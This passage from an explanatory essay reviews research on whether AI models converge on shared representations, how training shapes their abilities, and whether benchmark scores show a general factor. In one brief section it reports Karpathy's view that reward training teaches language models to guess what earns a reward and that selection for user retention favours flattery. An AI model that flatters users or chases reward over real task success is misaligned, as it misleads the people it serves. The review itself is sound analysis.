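Researchers have since disputed how much of the convergence is real. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons larger networks can appear more alike when they are not. Larger networks may represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which raises some similarity scores by chance. They may also have more layers, which gives researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for both effects, the team repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only similarity above the level found in the shuffled data.

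After this correction, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which items are close to which, but not on the distances between them.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubted that even the neighbours match closely. In a small collection, two models may share a nearest neighbour only because the collection contains nothing closer. When the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between vision and language models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62. The vision and language models still shared broad categories but arranged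 items within them differently. For example, a vision model might match a car with others in the same pose, and a language model might match it with others of the same make. Recent language models also did not follow the original trend when the researchers ranked them by reasoning benchmarks.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), the latest comparison, attributes much of the disagreement to differences in how strict the tests are. The researchers found that correcting a score for the best-matching layers can itself remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, CKA kept rising with the size of the language model, so they consider convergence on the whole pattern an open question. They also attribute the fall in overlap at least partly to the test becoming finer in a larger collection, because the ten nearest neighbours are closer together. That is compatible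 with what Koepke and colleagues say about detail.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (Shi et al., 2026) looked for convergence in the shortest network of links that connects all the items. About 88% of the links shared by vision and language models joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this test mostly repeats the neighbour test.

The evidence suggests that vision and language models resemble each other coarsely, and that models trained on the same kind of data resemble each other more closely. It does not establish that all these models are converging on the same representation of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that the resemblance may partly reflect spurious correlations. This matters less for our question than for the claim about reality, because systems that pick up the same spurious correlations still resemble one another.

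Huh and colleagues acknowledge a more practical limitation. AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, and they favour designs that suit the available hardware. If this explains part of the convergence, the convergence might not extend to AI that people develop with other aims or hardware. The argument also doesn't cover special-purpose systems, which can take shortcuts that are useless elsewhere.

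### Human-like mistakes

If learning from human text makes a system think like us, the system might also make our mistakes. People judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. For example, many people accept the argument that all students are readers, some readers write essays, and therefore some students write essays. Far fewer accept the same argument with "are professors" in place of "write essays", although both versions are invalid for the same reason. Psychologists call this influence of subject matter on reasoning a content effect.

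Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and LLMs the same new problems. Both judged arguments more accurately when the logically correct answer agreed with common beliefs, and the problems that people found harder tended to be harder for the models too. Another task asked which cards to turn over to check a rule. Suppose the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other, and the cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The correct choice is D and 7, but people often pick D and 3. People do better with realistic rules, such as one about the legal drinking age, and so did several of the models. The models generally did better than people on this task, but the content of the rules affected them more.

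Those results are now history, since they came from systems such as Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Later work has found content effects in further kinds of logical inference, according to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025). But the size of the effect now varies enormously. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models, 12 of which were more accurate when belief and logic agreed. These are the results for four of them, rounded to whole percentages:

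| Model | Accuracy when belief and logic agree | Accuracy when they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82% | 35% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99% |

Gemini is almost always right on these problems, which leaves little room for a gap, so harder problems might still reveal one. But at this level of difficulty, the human-like weakness has almost disappeared from the best of these models. It persists in people, and even academic mathematicians get the abstract version of the card task right less than half the time, according to research that Lampinen and colleagues cite. LLMs seem to have acquired this weakness by learning from human text, and better systems can largely lose it.

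A second case comes from experiments in which Holyoak and his colleagues gave early versions of ChatGPT new analogy problems involving patterns of digits, pairs of words and short stories. Its scores ranged from somewhat below the college-student average to somewhat above it, and the things that made problems hard for people had a similar effect on ChatGPT. Holyoak cautions that LLMs don't have human limits on memory and attention, so they may solve analogies by methods that people can't use.

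Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell replied in 2024 with altered problems. In a standard letter puzzle, the solver sees *abcd* change to *abce* and has to work out what *ijkl* should change to. Lewis and Mitchell set the same sort of puzzle with a scrambled alphabet, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. People still did well, but the GPT models did much worse. Holyoak and his colleagues Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu answered that the altered puzzles also require counting along the new alphabet, which these models did badly. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code solved them about as well as people.

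These experiments are also dated, because they tested GPT-4 and earlier models. A person who can solve the standard puzzle can nearly always count along a list of letters, so a system that can do only the first has a different profile of abilities from ours, whichever side was right about analogy.

Human text is also unlikely to give a system any one person's mix of abilities, because it comes from millions of people, including chemists, poets and beginners in both fields. A system that learned to predict what all of them write could know more than any one of them, but learn little about skills that people rarely put into words, such as riding a bicycle.

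### What convergence would predict

If powerful AI systems arrive at the same solutions, they should differ little from one another and might make the same mistakes, but their shared profile of abilities could still be unlike the human one. If they learn in a general way, a system that is better in one field should usually be better in others, so benchmark scores should show a general factor.

Even minds that solve problems in the same way can have different strengths. Suppose a person and an AI system both break problems into parts, but the person can keep track of four parts at a time and the system four hundred. The system will be far better at problems with hundreds of parts. The person may still be better at a three-part problem if the parts involve judging how a colleague feels.

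*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) looked for such a difference inside 16 language models, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. CKA similarity between pairs of models averaged 0.875 in the layers before a model's activity began to indicate whether it would answer correctly, and 0.274 in later layers. The models apparently took in the questions in similar ways and then processed them differently.

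The first of those numbers calls for caution, because untrained networks with random settings scored 0.864 on the same kind of comparison, higher than the 0.612 for trained ones. Much of the similarity may therefore come from the networks' design rather than from what they learned. The 14 smaller models in the study answered between 25% and 71% of the problems correctly, so models can be highly similar on this measure and still differ greatly in ability.

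## The case that an AI's abilities follow its training

Many people who work with LLMs explain a system's strengths and weaknesses by how its developers made it. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) names three things to look at: the task the system practised in training (for LLMs of that time, predicting the next word), the examples it practised on (text from the internet), and the design of the network (a type called a transformer). The paper compares this with two related birds. Clark's nutcrackers depend on hidden seeds far more than scrub jays do, and they do better on tests of spatial memory. If AI abilities follow training in the same way, a forecaster can base predictions on the training, without assuming that the system will resemble a person or a random pick from all possible minds.

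### What shaped animals and what shapes language models

In *The space of minds*, a blog post from November 2025, Karpathy compares the pressures on animals with those on LLMs. Animals had to keep a body alive in a dangerous world, compete for status and mates, and deal with allies and rivals. In his view, these pressures gave them fear and a drive for power, and led them to devote a lot of mental effort to understanding other minds.

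The pressures on LLMs differ from those that shaped human intelligence. Most of their training signal comes from imitating human text. Developers then reward them for solving assigned problems, which Karpathy thinks teaches them to guess what will earn a reward. Companies also test versions on many users and keep the ones people come back to, which favours flattery.

Karpathy expects these pressures to make LLMs more jagged than animals. A jagged system combines abilities that are very strong by human standards with failures that are surprising by those standards. An animal faces many kinds of problems, including opponents that look for its weaknesses, and failing at any of them can kill it. Miscounting the r's in "strawberry" doesn't kill an LLM, so there is less pressure to remove that weakness.

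Karpathy's argument is overstated for animals, since plenty of people who can't draw or sing live long lives. It works better for abilities that survival depended on, such as seeing, walking and reading faces, which nearly everyone has. The pressure on LLMs could also change. If a developer tested every version on thousands of varied tasks and rejected any that failed one badly, its systems would face pressure closer to what animals faced. The argument therefore supports a stronger forecast about systems made in the current way than about AI in general.

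### Why checkable work improves fastest

Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, suits some kinds of work much better than others. The system attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. Karpathy writes in *Verifiability* that the system must be able to start again and make many attempts efficiently, and that an automated process must be able to reward each attempt.

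Mathematics problems with known answers and programs with automatic tests meet all three conditions. If a system solves a problem only once in a hundred tries, 10,000 attempts will still give it about 100 successes to learn from. Advising a company on whether to enter a new market meets none of them, because the company can try only once and may wait years for the result. Karpathy expects work like this to lag, because a system has to learn it by imitation or by generalising from other training.

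In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei argues that AI gets easier to train on a task in proportion to how easily someone can check the solutions. He calls this the "verifier's law". The proportion can't be exact, since verifiability has no unit. People can also make a task easier to check, for example by providing a list of Dutch footballers to check names against, or test cases for code. So forecasters trying to predict what will improve next should look at which automatic checks developers are building.

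Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy's review of that year, which describes training on automatically verifiable rewards as the major new stage in making LLMs. Models' abilities seem to fit this training. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach describes models that are extremely good at code and mathematics but give foolish answers about whether to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to be there too. However, mathematics and code were already advancing quickly when Karpathy wrote *Verifiability*, so their lead doesn't show that he could have predicted it. A harder test would be whether models improve faster in other fields after someone finds a way to check their answers there automatically.

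### Skill that developers can buy with data

If developers can train a system heavily on one kind of task, a high score on that task may be weak evidence of its other abilities. The AI researcher François Chollet made this point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). With unlimited examples or built-in knowledge, a developer can produce a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but hardly generalises beyond them. Chollet therefore treats skill as the output of intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising.

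Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and both learn to solve 90% of puzzles of a certain type, one after 20 examples and the other after 20 million. They are equally skilled at these puzzles, but if both then get 20 examples of a new type, we should expect the first to do much better.

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Official scoring uses private puzzles, so a system can't simply memorise the answers. Even so, recent reasoning models score close to the maximum on the first version, according to *PotARCin* (2026).

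*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test's third version, describes how a developer could train a model to have this skill too. The developer asks a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, uses a program to check the solutions, trains the model on the reasoning, and repeats. The paper argues that this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. It reports that Google's Gemini 3, when tested, used ARC's code for matching numbers to colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), an earlier report on the same phenomenon, also leaves open whether it was accidental.

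The colour code is good evidence that ARC material was in Gemini's training data, but it doesn't show how much of the score depended on that material. Both papers accept that current reasoning systems have some fluid intelligence and can adapt to somewhat unfamiliar tasks if they know the general area. *PotARCin* addresses the more precise question of whether a system that has inferred a rule can reuse it in closely related applications, as someone who had understood the rule usually could.

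Chollet's distinction limits what we can infer about a system's abilities from its training data. We can infer the most about tasks for which developers have supplied a lot of practice. For a task with few examples, we also need to know how efficiently the system learns, which we can't determine from a list of its training data.

### Specific talents and general learners

In November 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge asked why people have specific talents that practice doesn't seem to explain. Neural networks seem to learn whatever developers show them. In his view, one model is better at mathematics and another at art only if their training data differed.

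Millidge draws very badly, though he can picture scenes in detail and quickly learns musical instruments and touch-typing. He learned to draw much more slowly than peers who started at about the same level. In mathematics, he grasped new ideas almost at once without studying outside class. He thinks differences in learning speed usually come first, and that people then practise what they learn quickly, which makes the differences larger.

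People's uneven abilities are puzzling because the cortex, the brain's outer layer, looks mostly uniform and seems to use a general method of learning. A difference in the whole brain, such as in its number of neurons, should make a person better or worse at everything. Damage to one region should affect more than the ability to draw. Evolution can't have produced a gene for programming, because people have only been programming for a few generations. Millidge suspects that people inherit biases that make some subjects easier to learn, but he can't explain how the brain would implement them.

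If he is right about networks, two systems trained on the same data should have much the same strengths, while two pupils in the same class may not. But he describes the post as musing, calls his evidence on networks anecdotal and says he knows of no systematic study. In a footnote, he says that random starting settings might give networks talents too subtle for anyone to have noticed. Researchers have tested the effect of these settings directly by training models that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the settings.

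His evidence on people is also thin, because most of it comes from his own childhood. Pupils who had the same lessons may not have had the same practice, since one of them may have drawn at home for years. The study of mathematically precocious children has the same problem.

### Abilities that leave little trace in text

An AI may also be weak at something because its training data contain little of the relevant human thinking. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) point out in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that training data mostly record what people wrote or did, and seldom the mental processes behind it. They use "cognitive dark matter" to mean abilities that shape intelligent behavior but are under-represented in standard training data.

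The main example is metacognition, the ability to monitor and correct one's own thinking. A writer who notices that an argument is failing and starts again will usually publish only the final version, so a model trained on published text has few examples of this to learn from. The list also includes cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, coming up with a new explanation for what one observes, social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence. Episodic memory, the memory of particular past events, is in a middle group of abilities, where AI has made partial progress.

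Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models from late 2025, ten times each, to write a web application with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. No model did this reliably, and the most common fault was an invalid chess position. The researchers also gave Claude Code, a programming tool that can run software and respond to feedback, repeated chances to correct its work. It kept using the same failing strategy, although it could have checked the positions with a chess library the program had already loaded.

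The failure looks like poor self-monitoring, but it doesn't fit Wei's law well. A computer can check a chess position instantly, so developers could easily have trained models to get this right, but apparently they hadn't. Forecasters therefore need to know which tasks developers chose to train on, as well as which tasks are easy to verify.

Mineault and colleagues also studied how success falls as tasks get longer, measuring a task's length by how long it takes a person. For each model, they divided the length of task it completes 80% of the time by the length it completes 50% of the time. If the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of a task, this ratio is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32. A lower ratio means that success falls more slowly on long tasks. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were close to 0.32. The ratio was about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos in 2026, and 0.04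 for people.

If a model and a person each succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, the curves that Mineault and colleagues fitted imply that the person would complete about 60% of ten-hour tasks and the model about 34%. If the risk of failure were constant, both would complete 11%. Between GPT-4 and Mythos, the length of task that models complete half the time grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio hardly changed. Mineault and colleagues suggest that newer models make fewer errors per step but are still worse than people at recovering from them.

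But the ratio alone can't show that models lack metacognition, because a ratio like the human one can arise without any recovery from errors. Suppose half the people attempting a task are experts who rarely fail, and the rest are beginners who mostly fail early. After an hour, most of those still going will be experts, so the group's risk of failure will have fallen even if no individual's has.

The survey of benchmarks has a different weakness. It used GPT-5.2 to sort 37 benchmarks from the launch documents of three models by the abilities they test. Only the second version of ARC and a test of customer service covered abilities in the "rarely explored" group. But the classification had put abilities in that group because AI researchers had rarely explored them, so the shortage of benchmarks partly follows from the definition. The shortage still matters, because developers may not notice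 a weakness they don't measure.

They found a similar gap in brain research, where the large imaging datasets mostly cover vision and language, which AI already does well. Those datasets can't explain why LLMs are good at language, since LLMs learned it from text. The researchers argue that the data needed to fill the other gaps don't exist yet.

### Predictions from next-word training

The view is useful for forecasting only if someone can predict a weakness from a system's training before testing for it. The best attempt is by McCoy and colleagues, who studied GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. They also expected it to do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text and, to a lesser degree, when the question is, even if the task has a single correct answer that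 doesn't depend on likelihood.

The argument about answers uses Bayes' rule. The best output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

where the first term is how well the output explains the input, and the second is how common the output is in general. If a coded message has only one possible meaning, the first term should settle the matter. But a network's estimates are imperfect. Suppose it gives the correct but odd sentence 0.6 on the first term and a wrong but ordinary sentence 0.1. If the ordinary sentence is ten times as common, it wins by 1 to 0.6. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that LLMs literally do this calculation, only that their behavior should look as if they did.

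One test used simple ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common online, where people use it to hide spoilers, while a shift of 2 is no harder but about 60 times rarer. Both models did much better with 13. In one example with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," when the correct answer was a remark that something had not been exactly planned from the beginning.

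GPT-4's accuracy fell in each of these comparisons:

| Task | What varied | Likelier case | Less likely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of 13 | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Version of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding a shift of 13 | Question | 21% | 11% |

We would hardly have expected this pattern from a comparison with people. Someone who can shift letters by 13 places can also shift them by 12, so we would normally call this a single skill.

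GPT-4 already existed when McCoy and colleagues made these predictions, and they published the predictions and the results together. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) offers a better test because it applies the same ideas to a newer kind of system. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through problems in steps before answering. On the cipher task, its preview version's accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

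The gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared with o1. It scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters, which people rarely do, though it used far more text to work out the second kind. When the words to be sorted all began with *i*, which made sorting harder, o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

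McCoy and colleagues say that o1's improvements and remaining weaknesses both support their approach, since its training rewarded reasoning and probably also included predicting text. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the approach hard to refute. They could have attributed the weakness to text prediction if it had stayed the same, or its disappearance to the reasoning training. The reverse pattern, in which a system does better on rare tasks and unlikely answers, would count against them, but they didn't find it. Their approach predicted the direction of the differences in o1 but not their size.

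They predicted only that one task would be harder for LLMs than another, not that LLMs couldn't do the harder one. These results are from 2024, and later systems may show weaker effects or show them only on harder problems.

### Forecasts and explanations after the fact

It is much easier to explain a failure after seeing it than to predict it, and a plausible explanation can still be incomplete. For example, the way LLMs process text can't fully explain why they miscount the letters in a word. Their input is divided into chunks called tokens, which are often whole words, so it doesn't show the individual letters. But when McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that each formed a single token, both got more than 99% right, so they had information about the letters.

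McCoy and colleagues found a pattern in counting that follows from training. In one example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29, and 30 is much more common in text than 29. Their explanation has an advantage over the one about tokens because it also predicts which other counts should be wrong.

Companies also keep many details of their training secret, which makes forecasting harder. McCoy and colleagues, for example, had to infer that o1's training included predicting text. Even full access to the data wouldn't settle how far practice in one area helps in another. A system trained on mathematics might become better at law, or only at mathematics, and Karpathy himself leaves this open, appealing to what he calls the "magic of generalization".

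Mineault and colleagues accept that it is hard to predict what models will fail at and why, and that newer models may well handle their chess task. They propose training AI on records of human thinking, including eye movements, people's spoken accounts of how they solve problems, and brain activity, starting with about 500 hours of data. Their theory suggests an experiment using such records. If abilities follow training data, a model trained on records of people monitoring their own work should improve more at noticing its mistakes than an identical model given the same amount of ordinary text. No one has yet shown that such training has this effect.

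## Whether AI abilities rise together as human abilities do

If getting better at mathematics also makes a model better at law, models that do well on one benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems) should usually do well on others. Researchers have treated models as the test-takers and found the same pattern that Spearman found in people, with stronger correlations. But the ways companies make and test models could produce such correlations even if models have nothing like human general intelligence.

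### How to find a general factor in AI systems

A researcher starts with a table that has one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. Since benchmarks differ in scale and difficulty, the researcher converts each score into the number of standard deviations above or below the average model, then correlates every pair of columns and extracts the first principal component, as with human test scores. If every benchmark has a positive weight in that component, and the component captures a large share of the variance, there is a general factor in the statistical sense.

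If every pair among K tests correlates at r, the component's share follows the same rule as in people. Its variance is 1 for a test's correlation with itself plus r for each of the other K − 1 tests, out of a total of K, so the share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

The component captures 77% of the variance in five tests that correlate at 0.71, and 37% in ten that correlate at 0.3. It still captures 20% in five uncorrelated tests, because it can always capture as much as a single test does. A high share therefore means less when there are few tests, and comparing studies by their correlations is safer.

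Large correlations can also arise by chance when only a handful of models are tested. To account for this, researchers use parallel analysis, which repeats the calculation many times on random scores for the same number of models and tests. They keep a factor only if it is larger than the corresponding factor in at least 95% of the random sets.

### Twelve tests and 591 models

Ilić and Gignac took their data from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. In March 2024 the site had scores for 3,862 models, many of them slight variants of one another. They removed near-copies with a clustering program, then models of the same size with similar names, which left 591. Two larger samples, filtered less strictly, gave much the same results.

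The 12 tests covered common sense, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Models with more parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training) tended to score higher on the factor, with a correlation of 0.54. The gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters.

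Even when there is a strong general factor, a model can be better at some tasks than others. The average model got 74% on a test of resolving ambiguous sentences and 18% on a test of school mathematics problems, but scores on the two tests correlated at 0.69, so models that did better on one usually did better on the other.

The structure below the general factor was simpler than in people. Ilić and Gignac had expected four broad abilities, in line with CHC theory, but a statistical model with four gave impossible results, and they found only one, which combined reading with specialist knowledge. Scores on law, ethics and philosophy correlated at 0.98 with scores on health. A person's knowledge of these fields depends a lot on what they studied, whereas an LLM's training text usually covers them all.

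The correlations among the AI tests are higher than the 0.45 to 0.50 usually found in people, but some of the gap comes from measurement error, which lowers correlations. Human scores contain more of this error because people get tired and distracted and can't answer thousands of questions. The 12 AI tests had a median reliability of 0.97, where 1 means no error. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of the subtests in the Wechsler scales, a standard IQ battery, between about 0.75 and 0.88. They put the average correlation among the verbal subtests between 0.55 and 0.60. Dividing the middle of that range by the reliability gives a corrected correlation of 0.65 to 0.77. The same correction for the models gives about 0.75. On tests that mostly use language, abilities may therefore correlate about as strongly in people as in models.

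Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning knowledge and skill acquired through training. Gignac had argued earlier that an intelligence test must be novel to the test-taker, and that LLMs showed more evidence of achievement than of intelligence. Achievement is the safer interpretation given the tests they used. None measured spatial ability, memory or speed, and the three meant to measure fluid intelligence were two sets of mathematics problems and a test of common sense.

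### The same pattern in newer models

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks, using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, used the same company's results as of 6 July 2026. The company tests some models at several reasoning settings, and 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks in the study. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average, and the first component captured 79% of the variance. Parallel analysis supported a single factor in both studies, but they don't independently confirm each other because they share a data source.

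AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even those that test different skills. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types, such as mathematics and coding. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in creative work, where one factor explained 81.5% of the variance in the scores of 83 models across six domains.

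Scores on safety tests rise together less consistently. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that a single factor explained only 47% of the variance. Three factors were needed to fit the data, and one benchmark correlated negatively with others in its group because models that refused requests more strictly did worse on it. Refusing reflects conduct more than ability, so these results don't count against a general factor of ability, but they do show that the method doesn't find one strong factor in every set of AI scores.

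Ability tests also show some structure beyond the general factor. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) estimated models' abilities in separate academic subjects. Ability in most subjects was close to general ability, with mathematics and physics departing from it most clearly. Earlier studies that Zhu reviews found three factors in 29 models and eight in 60. These counts differ partly because researchers use different rules for deciding how many factors to keep.

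Zhu tested whether such extra structure helps predict scores on four benchmarks of professional and computer-based work, predicting each from the other 11. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variance, and three factors accounted for 81%. The three factors did better than the average with the linear methods that predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. A single number therefore accounts for most of the differences between these models, and the remainder is small but probably not all noise.

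### Why models are not like a sample of people

Psychologists usually test people who grew up separately and whom nobody designed to do well on the tests. Each AI company, however, tries to make its new model better than the last at everything customers care about. This broad improvement over time can create a general factor by itself. Suppose that half the variance in scores on every benchmark comes from progress over time, and that scores on different benchmarks are unrelated among models released in the same month. Over the whole period, every pair of benchmarks will still correlate at 0.5, about as strongly as mental tests do in people.

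Krakauer measured how much progress over time contributes to the general factor in AI abilities. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so his main analysis used the 19 models that had scores on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component captured 90% of the variance. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. After he subtracted a straight-line trend over time, the benchmarks still correlated at 0.71 on average, and the first component captured 77% of the variance. Progress over time had strengthened the general factor but did not account for most of it.

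Zhu made a similar adjustment to the data from July 2026 but used a different measure, the first factor's share of the variance that three factors explain together. This share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of the drop is very uncertain because there were only 96 configurations, and the 95% interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Zhu counted each underlying model only once, the share fell by 24 points.

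Even after the effect of release date is removed, models still differ in size. Companies often release a large and a small version of a model together, and the large one is usually better at most things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns, argues that existing methods don't properly separate a model's scale from its capabilities. Zhu reports that when Kearns removed the estimated effect of scale, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the human figure.

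Newer and larger models really are more able, so the effects of date and size on the correlation between abilities are not only distortions. Whether to remove these effects depends on the forecast. Someone who expects next year's best model to be much better at mathematics, and wants to know whether it will also be better at law, should leave them in, since the same progress may raise both abilities. Someone comparing two models released in the same month should remove them, and be less confident that the model that is better at mathematics is also better at law.

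Counting near-copies of a model as separate models distorts the correlations between benchmarks. If a leaderboard had 100 slight variants of one model and 100 of another that is worse at everything, every pair of benchmarks would correlate at almost 1, but the evidence would come from only two models. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn about this problem, which they call pseudo-replication, in *AI Cartography*, their analysis of more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. Many entries were modified or merged versions of a few base models. Who contributed a model explained about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the type of network did. They settled on a structure with a general factor and a further factor for each benchmark. Ilić and Gignac discarded 85% of their original models to reduce the problem, but models with different names can still have a common ancestor.

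Models also learn from much of the same text. This can make their abilities rise together, although the differences between models that a correlation requires must come from something else. A model that learns more thoroughly from a broad collection of text will improve at chemistry, history and grammar together, because the collection covers all three, whereas a person who learns quickly still has to choose which subjects to study.

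Finally, developers know the benchmarks and work to raise their scores on them. A company with the money to prepare its model for one popular benchmark can probably afford to prepare it for ten, so the scores will rise together even if nothing learned for one helps with another. The nearest human equivalent would be a country where some schools drilled their pupils on every part of an IQ test and others didn't drill them at all. Scores there would have a strong general factor, and much of it would come from this difference in drilling.

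### Is specialisation growing?

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI rose and then fell. In his account, companies first followed the same recipe of building larger models, so all abilities improved together, and later began to specialise in reasoning, coding and the use of tools. He divided the 22 models with scores on four of the benchmarks (all but graduate-level science) into four periods:

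| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall to 64% rests on only four models. If four models had random scores on four tests, the first component would capture roughly 60% of the variance on average, so a share of 64% is almost no evidence of how strong the factor is. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible with so few models, and calls the second factor that seems to appear in this group only suggestive.

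He puts more weight on the two middle periods. The share fell from 92% to 77% between them, with five benchmarks and seven models in each period. He attributes the fall to real differences in how companies were building models, because a general trend would have had little time to develop in a few months. But the share can fall even if models have not become more specialised.

Suppose each score is the sum of a general part and a part specific to the benchmark, and the general part has nine times the variance of the specific part. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.90, and with five benchmarks the first component captures 92% of the variance. Now suppose the next group of models is half as spread out in general level, while the specific parts vary as much as before. The variance of the general part falls from 9 to 2.25, so the correlation drops to 2.25/3.25, or 0.69, and the first component's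 share drops to 75%. Both figures fall because the models have become more alike in general level, although their individual strengths and weaknesses are no larger than before. Something like this may have happened in 2024, when average scores rose from 59% to 80% and scores on several benchmarks were nearing the maximum.

For his other main evidence, Krakauer removed the general factor from the scores of the 19 models with five benchmarks. He subtracted the part of each score that the first component accounts for, then correlated the remainders, or residuals. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He concludes that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which models gain one ability partly at the expense of another.

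However, the method itself produces negative correlations. The first component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average from its scores. If a model's standardised scores are 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9, its average is 1.0 and the residuals are 0.2, 0, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. The residuals must sum to zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on at least one other.

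This fixes the average correlation almost exactly. If the K residuals of every model sum to zero, the variance of that sum is zero too. When each residual has variance v and the average covariance between two of them is c, this means

Kv + K(K − 1)c = 0,

so c/v, the average correlation, is −1/(K − 1). With five tests it is −0.25. Krakauer's −0.24 is therefore what we would expect from models with no trade-offs at all.

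The arithmetic fixes only the average, so the pattern among the pairs could still be informative. The residual correlation was +0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, +0.53 between school mathematics and programming, and −0.80 between school mathematics and graduate-level science. Krakauer interprets this pattern as two groups of tests, one of reasoning and one of routine execution. This is possible, but the correlation between competition mathematics and graduate-level science fell from +0.92 to +0.13 between the two middle periods, and he found no second factor in any of the seven samples where he could apply parallel analysis.

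His adjustment for release date is a better test for trade-offs, because it doesn't force the correlations to be negative. All ten were positive after this adjustment, and even school mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at 0.47. Models that were unusually good at one of these subjects for their release date also tended to be good at the other.

Krakauer also describes a "great rotation" in what the general factor measures, because adding the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 to the sample shifted the factor's weights by 6.4 degrees. The old and new weights still have a cosine similarity of 0.994, so they would rank most models in nearly the same order.

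Zhu still found a strong general factor in July 2026, on newer and harder benchmarks. If companies had continued to specialise since 2024, the factor should have been weak by then. The result isn't directly comparable with earlier ones, because the tests differ and Zhu's sample includes models from different dates, which strengthens the factor. These studies don't show that specialisation is increasing, though it may be.

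### One ability or many separate improvements

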